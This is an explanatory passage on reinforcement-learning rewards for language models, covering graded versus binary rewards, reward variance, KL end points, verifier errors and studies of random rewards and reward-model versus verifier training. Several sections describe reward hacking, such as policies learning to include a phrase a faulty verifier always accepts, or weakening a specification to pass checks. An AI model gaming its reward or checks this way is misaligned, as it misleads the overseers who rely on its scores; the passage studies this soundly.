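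A graded reward can still rank the failures. Suppose eight programs all fail, but pass 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 6 of ten tests. With the share of passed tests as the reward, the best program gets an advantage of +1.81, the two that passed four tests get +0.77, and the two that passed none get −1.29. Training then makes wrong programs more probable, which helps only if programs that pass more tests are closer to a correct one. A program that passes six tests by always returning zero may not lead to a correct program.

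*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of reward on programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Each task comes with a specification of what the program must guarantee for every possible input. The verifier turns the program and specification into logical statements to prove, called proof obligations. It usually also needs annotations that spell out intermediate steps, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. In one task, *annotation repair*, the policy receives a correct program and writes only the annotations. In the other, *code generation*, it writes both.

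The binary reward was 1 for a complete, honest proof and 0 otherwise. The graded reward starts from the share of obligations that the verifier could prove:

$$\Omega=\frac{\sum_c w_c\,r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Here $r_c$ is the proved share of the obligations in category $c$, and $w_c$ is that category's weight. For code generation, guarantees about the program's result have a weight of 1, and conditions that must hold when one part of the program calls another have a weight of 0.5. A program that meets two of three guarantees and all the calling conditions, with no other obligations, scores (0.667 + 0.5)/1.5, or 0.78. A complete proof adds 2 points. Because of penalties, a program that weakens its specification scores below any honest attempt, and a program that assumes what it should prove scores even lower. The number of obligations is fixed in advance, so the policy cannot raise its score by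 setting easier ones.

The table gives the percentage of test tasks on which a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model produced a complete proof.

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Imitation of reference proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Binary reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Graded reward | 76.7 | 93.5 |

The graded reward made a large difference in code generation and almost none in annotation repair. Ma and colleagues attribute its advantage to groups in which every attempt fails. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the untrained model succeeded about equally often on both tasks. It may have failed consistently on a few code generation problems and only occasionally on many repair problems, but the average success rates don't show how the failures were distributed.

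The two runs also differed in more than partial credit, since only the graded reward included penalties. For code generation, each run used a frozen helper model to rewrite the annotations, and the binary run's helper had learned from binary rewards. The helper cannot explain most of the gap, because training with the graded reward reached 88.7 per cent without one. The team reported each run's best checkpoint on the test tasks, so all the trained scores are somewhat optimistic.

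A graded reward can also speed up training without improving the final result. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026) trained a 3.8-billion-parameter model to stop producing facts about a chosen subject, such as the author Stephen King. The binary reward was 1 if an answer contained no term from a forbidden list and 0 otherwise. A graded reward was $e^{-n/\tau}$, where $n$ is the number of forbidden terms in the answer and $\tau$ is a constant. With $\tau=2$, for example, an answer with one forbidden term earns 0.61 and an answer with five earns 0.08, while the binary reward is 0 for both.

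The graded rewards reached a similar level of forgetting up to three times faster than the binary reward. After 1,500 steps, however, the model trained with the exponential reward recalled slightly more of the forbidden facts than the model trained with the binary reward, 0.379 against 0.372 on fill-in-the-blank questions. This difference is far smaller than the variation between subjects. Both rewards are calculated by counting words, so a checkable reward can also be graded.

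### How widely a reward model spreads its scores

A reward model rarely gives eight answers exactly the same score, but it may give them nearly the same score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the effect of this with a quantity they call *reward variance*. For one prompt, it is the variance of the scores that the reward model gives to answers sampled from the policy:

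$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, whereas variance depends on the distances between their scores. A reward model that scores three equally likely answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks them exactly as one that scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but the second has 1,600 times the variance.

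Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power of −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,600 therefore raises this minimum time about twelvefold. The bound also holds for increases in true quality, not only in the reward used for training, so training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower than training with an inaccurate one.

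To test this, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B with five trained reward models of varying accuracy. The true reward was a strong reward model, ArmoRM, which stood in for human judgement. They also built a sixth reward by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing the ranking. This reward ranked every pair of answers correctly, yet it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In roughly the first two passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

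After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial sixth reward, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ with other reward models. Accuracy matters more as training continues. With an inaccurate reward model, the true reward stopped rising sooner and could then fall.

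Variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's typical answers well and another's poorly. In a second experiment with public reward models, the best one differed between policies. This may help explain why some top-scoring reward models in the tests by Malik and colleagues hardly improved a policy built from a different base model. High variance alone was not enough. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and increased its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the true reward as much as others did.

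The main experiments used RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average score of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would undo any uniform compression of the scores within a group. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also apply to GRPO. The division cannot help when noise is larger than the real differences between answers, because it magnifies both.

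### Where a KL penalty makes training stop

The advantage determines the direction of each step. With a KL penalty, the standard goal also has a definite end point. It is the policy on which DPO relies, here called $\pi^*$, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z$. One line shows why no other policy does better. For a single prompt, substituting $\pi^*$ into the definition of the KL divergence and rearranging gives

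$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training maximises the left side. On the right, $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the last divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

With a binary reward and $\beta=0.5$, every correct answer gets a factor of $e^2$, or 7.39, and every wrong one gets a factor of 1. A policy that starts with a 20 per cent success rate has 0.25 odds of success. Multiplying by 7.39 gives odds of 1.85, or a success rate of 65 per cent. With $\beta=0.1$, the same policy would end with a success rate above 99.9 per cent.

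All correct answers get the same reward, so the update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and the ratios between them don't change. If one correct solution starts at 15 per cent and another at 5 per cent, they end at about 49 and 16 per cent, and the first is still three times as likely as the second.

A graded reward changes the odds between any two answers with different scores. Suppose three answers start out equally likely and score 1, 2 and 3. With $\beta=0.5$, their factors are $e^2$, $e^4$ and $e^6$, and their final shares are about 2, 12 and 87 per cent. The policy would give the top-scoring answer nearly nine times in ten, even if all three were acceptable advice.

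In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 between the scores of two answers means a 73 per cent preference, or odds of 2.7 to 1. If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta=1$, the best policy produces them in those proportions. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 squares the odds to 7.4 to 1, so the preferred answer appears 88 per cent of the time. A value of $\beta$ below 1 turns a moderate preference among readers into a stronger one in the policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, which is one reason values of $\beta$ from different projects are hard to compare.

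Training rarely reaches this end point, because it runs for a limited number of steps, and GRPO's rescaling of the rewards changes their balance with the penalty. Many RLVR runs also drop the penalty, as Yin and colleagues did, although Ma and colleagues kept it for their Dafny programs. Without the penalty, a policy that always gives one correct answer scores the same as one that varies between a hundred, so the objective no longer favours keeping the original odds. In the simplified model of GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), the correct solution that started out most probable eventually replaces all the others.

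### Random errors in a binary reward

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$ and rejects a correct one with probability $b$, whatever else the answer contains. A correct answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. If the policy is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$p(1-b)+(1-p)a=a+(1-a-b)\,p$$

With a perfect verifier, the expected reward would be just $p$. The constant $a$ has no effect because the advantage subtracts the mean. The errors therefore multiply the useful signal by $1-a-b$, which statisticians call Youden's index, or $J$. With 10 per cent false accepts and 20 per cent false rejects, $J$ is 0.7. The signal is weaker, but correct answers still earn more on average than wrong ones, so training still moves the policy in the right direction. If $a+b=1$, the reward carries no information, and if $a+b>1$, wrong answers earn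 more on average than correct ones.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change. In this example, for a policy that is right a quarter of the time, the errors reduce the expected difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong answer from 2.31 to 1.57, or 68 per cent of its original size.

Rad and colleagues call this effect "rate, not fate". In their simplified model, any positive $J$ eventually leads to perfect accuracy, and errors only slow the learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and added random errors to the test results. As predicted, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. But errors lowered the final scores in runs of limited length. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.8 with clean rewards. With $J$ at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts.

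With a KL penalty, random errors also change the end point of training. They reduce the difference in expected reward between correct and wrong answers from 1 to $J$, so the best policy multiplies the odds of success by $e^{J/\beta}$. With $J=0.7$ and $\beta=0.5$, the policy that started at 20 per cent success ends at 50 per cent instead of 65, however long it trains.

Some models learn well even when many of the rewards are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH500 with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the questions. With clean rewards it reached 75.9 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed for only 30 per cent of the questions, although $J$ was then 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

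How the errors are distributed also matters. In a separate study by Plesner and colleagues on programming, reversing up to 15 per cent of whole groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10 per cent of individual verdicts lowered it by between 3.0 and 4.7. The GRPO formula may explain why. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, reversing the whole group gives eight identical rewards, so every advantage is still zero. If each verdict instead has a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, 57 per cent of such groups will contain at least one false accept, and a lone false accept gets an advantage of +2.65.

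### Errors that depend on the answer

The derivation assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same for every answer. This assumption fails for a program that checks answers, because it gives the same answer the same verdict each time. If it rejects "0.5" when the reference is "1/2", it will reject every answer in that form, and more samples will not cancel the error.

Suppose 60 per cent of a policy's answers are right, and another 2 per cent are wrong but contain a phrase that the verifier always accepts. The verifier rejects all other wrong answers. Its false-accept rate is 2/40, or 5 per cent, and $J$ is 0.95, so the formula predicts almost normal learning. But answers with the phrase earn 1, while the policy's average is 0.62, so training makes them more probable. On problems that the policy can't solve, they are the only answers that earn anything. As they become more common, the false-accept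 rate rises.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used hand-made error patterns on a simple task and found that neither the overall error rate nor $J$ predicted the outcome well. In similar experiments on arithmetic by Gupta and Joshi, the policy reached 85.6 per cent accuracy with a clean reward. When the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. If including the word worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to do it, because it earned too little reward compared with other answers.

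Errors in real verifiers are often milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on programming tasks with weak but widely used test suites, and found no increase in the share of wrong programs that passed. The suites accepted some wrong programs but still distinguished correct programs from wrong ones on average, and the models apparently found no easy way to exploit the gaps.

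*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested a different consistent error by replacing some reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30 per cent of the references replaced, most results stayed close to those with clean data. At 50 per cent and above, Llama got worse on mathematics and science and Qwen got worse on graph problems, but Qwen kept its gains on mathematics and science even at 70 per cent. The rewarded wrong answer differs for each question, so the policy cannot learn a single trick that earns reward on all of them.

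A reward model's biases tend to push the policy in the same direction across prompts, so the errors don't cancel out. If the reward model overrates bullet points, for example, the policy can raise its score on almost any prompt by adding them.

### Random rewards that raised test scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a reward decided by a coin toss could raise a test score by more than 20 points, even though such a reward has $a=b=0.5$ and $J=0$ and so should teach the policy nothing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using five rewards of decreasing quality. The model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH500 before training.

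| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Matching a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting some answer in the required box | 13.8 |

These gains mostly did not carry over to other models. With random or incorrect rewards, Llama and OLMo models stayed flat or got worse. The gains were also smaller on newer questions. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data was collected, the correct reward did clearly better than the others, which changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

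Shao and colleagues point out that if most of the answers random rewards favour are correct, most of the answers they penalise are correct too, so this cannot explain why random rewards help. They looked instead at how the answers changed. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its solutions, although it could not run the code. Solutions with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and those without were right 35.0 per cent of the time. After training on any of the poor rewards, about 90 per cent or more of the solutions contained code. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points, but the same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

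#### Whether clipping explains the gain

Shao and colleagues suggested that *clipping* could explain how a random reward favours code. GRPO often takes several steps on one batch of answers, and it stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once that probability has grown by a set proportion, often 20 per cent. A token at 50 per cent can therefore rise by 10 percentage points, but one at 1 per cent can rise by only 0.2 points. This limit could favour habits that are already common. When they switched clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, although individual runs rose or fell by chance.

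Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite with similar settings. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculated that it contributed at least 17 times less to the update than the unclipped part did. Random rewards also improved QwQ-32B and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. The Llama model rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH500 within 100 steps, before an unclipped run broke down. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no real progress when they trained it on harder AIME problems.

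Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more from random rewards because these rewards do less damage when most answers are correct. They measure damage as the difference between the total advantage that correct answers would get from a perfect reward and the total they actually get. A random reward gives correct answers a total advantage of zero on average, so the expected damage equals the full total from a perfect reward. That total is small for a strong model because the model has little left to learn. This can explain why a strong model is stable under random rewards, but not why it would improve.

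#### Memorised questions and low starting scores

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gains on MATH500 and concluded that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test during pretraining and that poor rewards helped it recall the answers. Given the first 60 per cent of each question, the model completed the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6 per cent of these unfinished questions correctly. On a newer test, it completed none of the questions exactly.

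They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. This is strong evidence that random rewards do not teach mathematics. However, the new problems were long sums with fractions, which differ from competition problems in more than novelty. For example, writing code may be less useful for solving them.

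Chen and colleagues argue that memorised questions cannot explain everything, since a smaller Qwen model that may also have seen MATH500 did not improve. However, their main evidence from outside the Qwen-Math family, a distilled Llama, does not settle the matter because, as they note, its base model and teacher both show signs of having seen the test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorised answers to particular layers of a Qwen network, but it counts any question that changed from wrong to right as leaked, so it assumes memorisation, the explanation that most needs testing.

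Part of the gain may come from underestimating the model's starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the untrained one did when properly tested. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's usual chat format sharply lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only made up for this. *Spurious Rewards* also reports that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise the score considerably.

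*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found a similar effect when training on a single problem. Before this training, up to about 20 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH500 were repetitive, compared with about 2 per cent for a small Llama model. Much of the gain came from fixing such problems of form, but rewarding correct answers produced a further gain that a format reward did not.

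These explanations can all be partly true. A random reward still moves the policy, because by chance some answers in a group get positive advantages and others negative ones. If a model does something useful only some of the time, such as ending its answer properly or recalling a known solution, a small change to the policy can raise its score a lot. In another setting, the same kind of change does nothing or causes harm. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random and other uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of logic puzzle.

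In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements" and advise researchers to test new methods on several model families. Training the same model with random rewards is another useful control, because only gains beyond those from random rewards can come from what the actual reward measures.

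## Which skills each kind of reward improves

Training on a reward usually improves the skill that the reward measures, at least at first. Its effect on other skills is harder to establish, because projects that use subjective rewards tend to differ from projects that use objective ones in many ways besides the reward.

### One model for opinions and another for facts

Ma and colleagues tested both kinds of reward in *Coevolving with the Other You*. For the subjective reward, GPT-2 Large continued a film review from its first two to eight tokens, and a sentiment classifier scored the continuation. For the objective reward, a compressed version of Llama-2-7B-chat attempted GSM8K problems and received a reward of 1 if the last number in its answer matched the key. The team ran each experiment for 100 rounds with three random seeds.

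The paper compared ordinary PPO with a new method, CORY, which trains two copies of the policy together. The second copy sees the first one's answer before writing its own, each receives the sum of both rewards, and they swap roles every five rounds. On film reviews, the two methods reached similar sentiment scores, but the PPO policy moved more than twice as far from the starting model. One PPO review continues "This is one of Jackies" with "marvelous marvelous splendid marvelous marvelous magnificent" and seven more words of praise. On GSM8K, the reward under PPO peaked after about 50 rounds and then fell. In the runs that broke down, the policy no longer stopped after answering. It invented a new question and answered that too, until it ran out of space. CORY was steadier on both tasks and solved 18 per cent of the GSM8K test problems.

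These curves can't show that a subjective reward is easier to learn from than an objective one, because the two experiments used different models, tasks and data. The film-review runs also generated 256 texts per round and the arithmetic runs 32, and the weight on the KL penalty was 0.3 in one and 0.01 in the other. Settings like these matter a great deal. On GSM8K, PPO collapsed at one learning rate but trained fairly steadily at a rate ten times lower, with the same reward. Neither experiment tested its policy on the other task, so the results don't show whether training for cheerful reviews affects arithmetic.

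### Separating the prompts from the reward

A typical RLVR project trains on mathematics with a verifier, while a typical RLHF project trains on conversation with a reward model, so the two differ in both prompts and reward. To separate these effects, Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the reward independently, keeping the starting model, the PPO settings and the number of training prompts the same.

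The experiments used three sets of 5,000 prompts. The Math set has competition problems. The Web set has questions from many subjects, mostly in science and engineering, with known answers. The Chat set has open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with a reference, or from Skywork-Reward-V2, an eight-billion-parameter reward model that scored the whole response without a reference. The two Math runs used the same problems in the same order.

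The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base in per cent. The names in brackets are the paper's own.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math, verifier (Math-RLVR) | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math, reward model (Math-RM) | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, verifier (Web-RLVR) | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
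| Web, reward model (Web-RM) | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model (Chat-RM) | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

All five policies improved by similar amounts on mathematics and programming. On MATH500, the Chat policy (last row) finished within a point of the policy trained on 5,000 checked problems. This is the most surprising result, because only 4.4 per cent of the Chat prompts, or about 220, were about mathematics or statistics, and the policy never had an answer checked. HumanEval scores rose by about as much with the Math and Web sets, which contained almost no programming, as with the Chat set, in which nearly a quarter of the prompts were about technology and computing.

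The team trained one configuration twice with different random seeds, which gives a rough estimate of the noise. The two runs differed by 2.0 points on MATH500, 1.5 on AIME and 1.8 on HumanEval. The MATH500 scores of the five policies are therefore too close to rank. The verifier's lead of 2.6 points over the Chat policy on AIME may be real, but one pair of runs is weak evidence.

The policies' scores on the two benchmarks of open-ended conversation differ clearly, depending on both the reward and the prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points with Math prompts and 12.7 with Web prompts. With the reward model, the score rose from 34.3 to 47.8 to 61.2 as the prompts became more open-ended. Training on more questions with the verifier did not have the same effect. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with the same verifier on 230,000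 Web questions, scored 30.3.

A likely reason is that two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways a reward model can score, while two travel recommendations can differ in tone, detail and usefulness. A verifier doesn't measure these qualities on any prompt. The Chat policy wrote longer responses, but length explains only a small part of the gap. When the researchers corrected the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, the Chat policy still led the Math verifier policy by 77.0 to 62.8.

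The verifier policies nevertheless improved a lot at conversation. Training only on competition problems with checked answers raised the Arena-Hard score from 26.5 to 64.2, which is 71 per cent of the gain from training on Chat prompts with a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, the share was 45 per cent.

Yin and colleagues also varied the number of Chat prompts. With 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 34.8, 46.4 and 61.2, while the MATH500 score was already 76.4 with the smallest set. They warn that the runs with more prompts also trained for more rounds, and judging by their other results, the number of rounds seems to have mattered more. After 40 rounds, the run with 5,000 prompts scored only 45.1 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly less than the run with 3,000 prompts scored after 30.

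### Using both rewards

The same study combined the two rewards in several ways. In the mixed runs, half of the 5,000 prompts came from the Chat set. In the sequential runs, the policy finished one full course of training and then began another.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math and Chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Math with verifier, Chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
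| Web with verifier, Chat with reward model | 77.6 | 11.4 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| Math with verifier, then Chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web with verifier, then Chat with reward model | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat with reward model, then Math with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat with reward model, then Web with verifier | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Under one reward model, replacing half of the Math prompts with Chat prompts added 19.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and did not measurably reduce skill in mathematics. Yin and colleagues conclude that using the verifier for the Math half slightly improves mathematics but weakens conversation somewhat. The loss in conversation looks real, but the gain in mathematics may not be. They trained the configuration in the first row twice, and its other run scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4 on AIME, almost the same as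 with the verifier.

In the two mixed runs that used both rewards, the team divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the scale of the verifier's. A different divisor would change how strongly each half of the prompts influences the policy, but the paper does not compare divisors.

Training on Math first and Chat second gave the best MATH500 score of any 4B run. However, its AlpacaEval 2 score was only 48.8, more than 12 points below that of the policy trained on Chat alone, even though the Chat stage was identical. Arena-Hard showed no such loss. When Chat came first, later training on Math lowered AlpacaEval 2 from 61.2 to 52.2, while later training on Web questions hardly changed it. The sequential runs had twice as many prompts and rounds as the others, and no run used the extra rounds to continue training on the same reward, so their higher scores may be due only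 to longer training.

### A larger model, another family and another judge

The team repeated the main comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used a Llama model that Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions because the pretrained version did not follow them reliably.

| Starting model | Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
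| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 68.4 | 8.5 | 32.9 | 14.2 | 45.6 |
| | Math, verifier | 82.4 | 13.5 | 87.2 | 35.6 | 69.0 |
| | Math, reward model | 79.8 | 14.9 | 88.4 | 39.1 | 74.7 |
| | Chat, reward model | 81.0 | 15.7 | 90.2 | 63.6 | 85.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 43.6 | 2.8 | 54.9 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| | Math, verifier | 46.8 | 3.5 | 56.7 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| | Math, reward model | 47.8 | 3.7 | 56.1 | 29.9 | 31.4 |
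| | Chat, reward model | 47.2 | 2.5 | 56.7 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

The larger Qwen model shows the same asymmetry. However, its Chat policy scores highest of the three on AIME and its Math verifier policy scores lowest, which casts doubt on the verifier's advantage on the hardest problems.

The Llama results agree on conversation but differ elsewhere. Training with the verifier hardly changed Llama's conversation scores, and no run raised HumanEval by more than 1.8 points, compared with about 20 to 26 for the 4B Qwen model. Neither reward taught Llama much mathematics, so these runs cannot show whether the two are equally good at teaching it.

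A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the three policies it graded in the same order, but with smaller gaps. On AlpacaEval 2, the Chat policy's lead over the two verifier policies was 26 to 31 points under the first judge but only 10.5 to 13.0 under Gemini. On Arena-Hard, the lead roughly halved, to just under 8 points. These leads are still well above the margin of error of about two points. Changing the reward model made less difference. Training with two smaller Skywork models gave AlpacaEval 2 scores of about 54, lower than with the largest one but far above any verifier run. Arena-Hard scores were slightly higher than with the largest model.

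### What the shared gains consist of

If mathematics and programming scores barely depend on which reward is used, as claimed, both rewards may teach the policy to reason better, or both may bring out abilities that the pretrained model already had but seldom used properly.

The results of Yin and colleagues provide a good deal of evidence for the second explanation. The policy training on Math with a verifier started at 58.5 per cent on HumanEval, fell to 7.3 after one pass through the prompts (four rounds), and reached 81.1 after five passes. The researchers attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format, and a model does not forget how to program and then relearn it from competition problems. Formatting also lowered the score of the untrained 8B model, which often wrote the codes for line breaks and tabs as literal text. Its MBPP score rose from 9.8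 to 43.1 per cent when the evaluation software repaired this.

Basic habits can also explain much of the verifier's effect on conversation. On Arena-Hard, 25.6 per cent of the 4B model's responses hit the length limit before training, compared with about 1 to 3 per cent afterwards. A model that learns to finish its answers to maths problems may also learn to finish other kinds of response. This fits the Llama results, because a model that already follows instructions has less room for this kind of improvement.

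Yin and colleagues argue that the gains on MATH500 come from better reasoning. They had a language model classify the wrong answers, and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6 per cent of all answers to about 20 per cent, while correct reasoning in a bad format was rare throughout. But they counted endlessly repeated text and restated questions as reasoning errors, so part of the fall came from the policy producing less of both.

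Yin and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that the reward model may recognise a correct solution without a reference. If so, replacing the verifier on Math prompts would swap an accurate measure of correctness for a noisier one, and noise mostly slows learning as long as the reward still favours right answers. The result would then show that this reward model can judge some mathematics, not that correctness is unimportant. Counting how often the reward model scores the policy's correct solutions above its wrong ones would test this directly, but the paper doesn't report that figure. The Chat run is harder to explain this way, because so few of its prompts involved mathematics.

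The study also lacks a run with random rewards, so it is unclear how much of a rise of seven or eight points required an informative reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, coin-toss rewards raised an older Qwen model's MATH500 score by nearly three times as much as Chat prompts did here. This doubt applies less to the finding about conversation, because different rewards on the same prompts produced different scores and the Llama model showed the same pattern.

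### Reward models and long reasoning

The policies in that study answered in a single turn without a long chain of reasoning. In *Language Models That Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained policies to write a long plan before answering an ordinary request. Asked for a series of tweets, for example, a trained policy lists the constraints, plans the sequence and checks the plan before answering. A reward model scores the final answer. For each policy that planned, Bhaskar et al. trained a matching one that answered directly.

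The experiments used about 7,500 requests from real chatbot users. Most policies first imitated around 6,000 responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without a written plan, and then trained on the reward. The table follows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through both stages. WildBench scores range from −100 to 100, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH500 | IFEval |
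|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | −7.0 | 45.2 | 75.6 |
| Imitation, direct answers | 33.5 | 12.1 | 28.8 | 70.8 |
| Then reward model, direct answers | 45.6 | 42.0 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| Imitation, with a plan | 34.5 | 14.3 | 40.6 | 72.3 |
| Then reward model, with a plan | 58.7 | 50.4 | 45.2 | 57.1 |

Across the models and training methods that Bhaskar and colleagues tried, policies that planned nearly always did better on the chat benchmarks than those that answered directly. In mathematics, however, the direct policy did better.

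The mathematics column supports the finding of Yin and colleagues that training on chat prompts with a reward model can raise scores on tasks with checkable answers. The MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also rose, from 54.0 to 65.8 in the direct version. Some of this gain is recovery from the imitation stage, which had lowered the score. The Qwen model scored 74.6 before any of this training and never returned to that level.

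Checkable skills do not always improve under a sensible reward, and instruction following, in the last column, is an exception. Training on the reward model lowered the Llama model's IFEval score by about 10 points without a plan and 15 with one. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which has trouble detecting whether a response obeys an instruction such as "do not use commas". The best reward model on RewardBench 2 was also weak at judging precise instructions. Yin and colleagues did not test this skill. Their "verifiable domains" are mathematics, science and programming, where a fluent, careful answer is often correct, but a fluent, careful answer can still contain commas it was told to avoid.

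Further runs started from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and varied one ingredient at a time. With the reward model fixed, training on real chat requests gave an average score of 35.4 on three chat benchmarks, compared with 32.2 for UltraFeedback, the source of Yin and colleagues' Chat prompts, and 25.5 for a general collection with many mathematics problems. This agrees with the effect of open-ended prompts in Yin and colleagues' study, but the choice of reward model mattered much more here. A newer Skywork model raised the chat average to 39.0, while ArmoRM, a weaker reward model, gave 14.8. Yin and colleagues compared only reward models of different sizes trained on the same preference data, so their conclusion that a small one is enough may hold only when that data is good.

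With the newer Skywork reward model, the score of the policy that planned fell from 61.1 to 47.7 per cent on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, but rose on a test of facts about less familiar subjects. These results only partly support the paper's claim that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat.

### Whether conversation needs a reward model

Yin and colleagues showed that checking answers to closed questions is a poor way to teach conversation. Their claim that gains in conversation require a reward model is broader than this result. Their Chat prompts have no reference answers, so they could not train on those prompts with a verifier.

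Other researchers have built checks for open-ended prompts. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns these prompts into multiple-choice questions so that a program can mark the policy's choice. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) uses reference answers to derive points of content and style that a program can look for. A simpler option is BLEU, a formula that measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference text.

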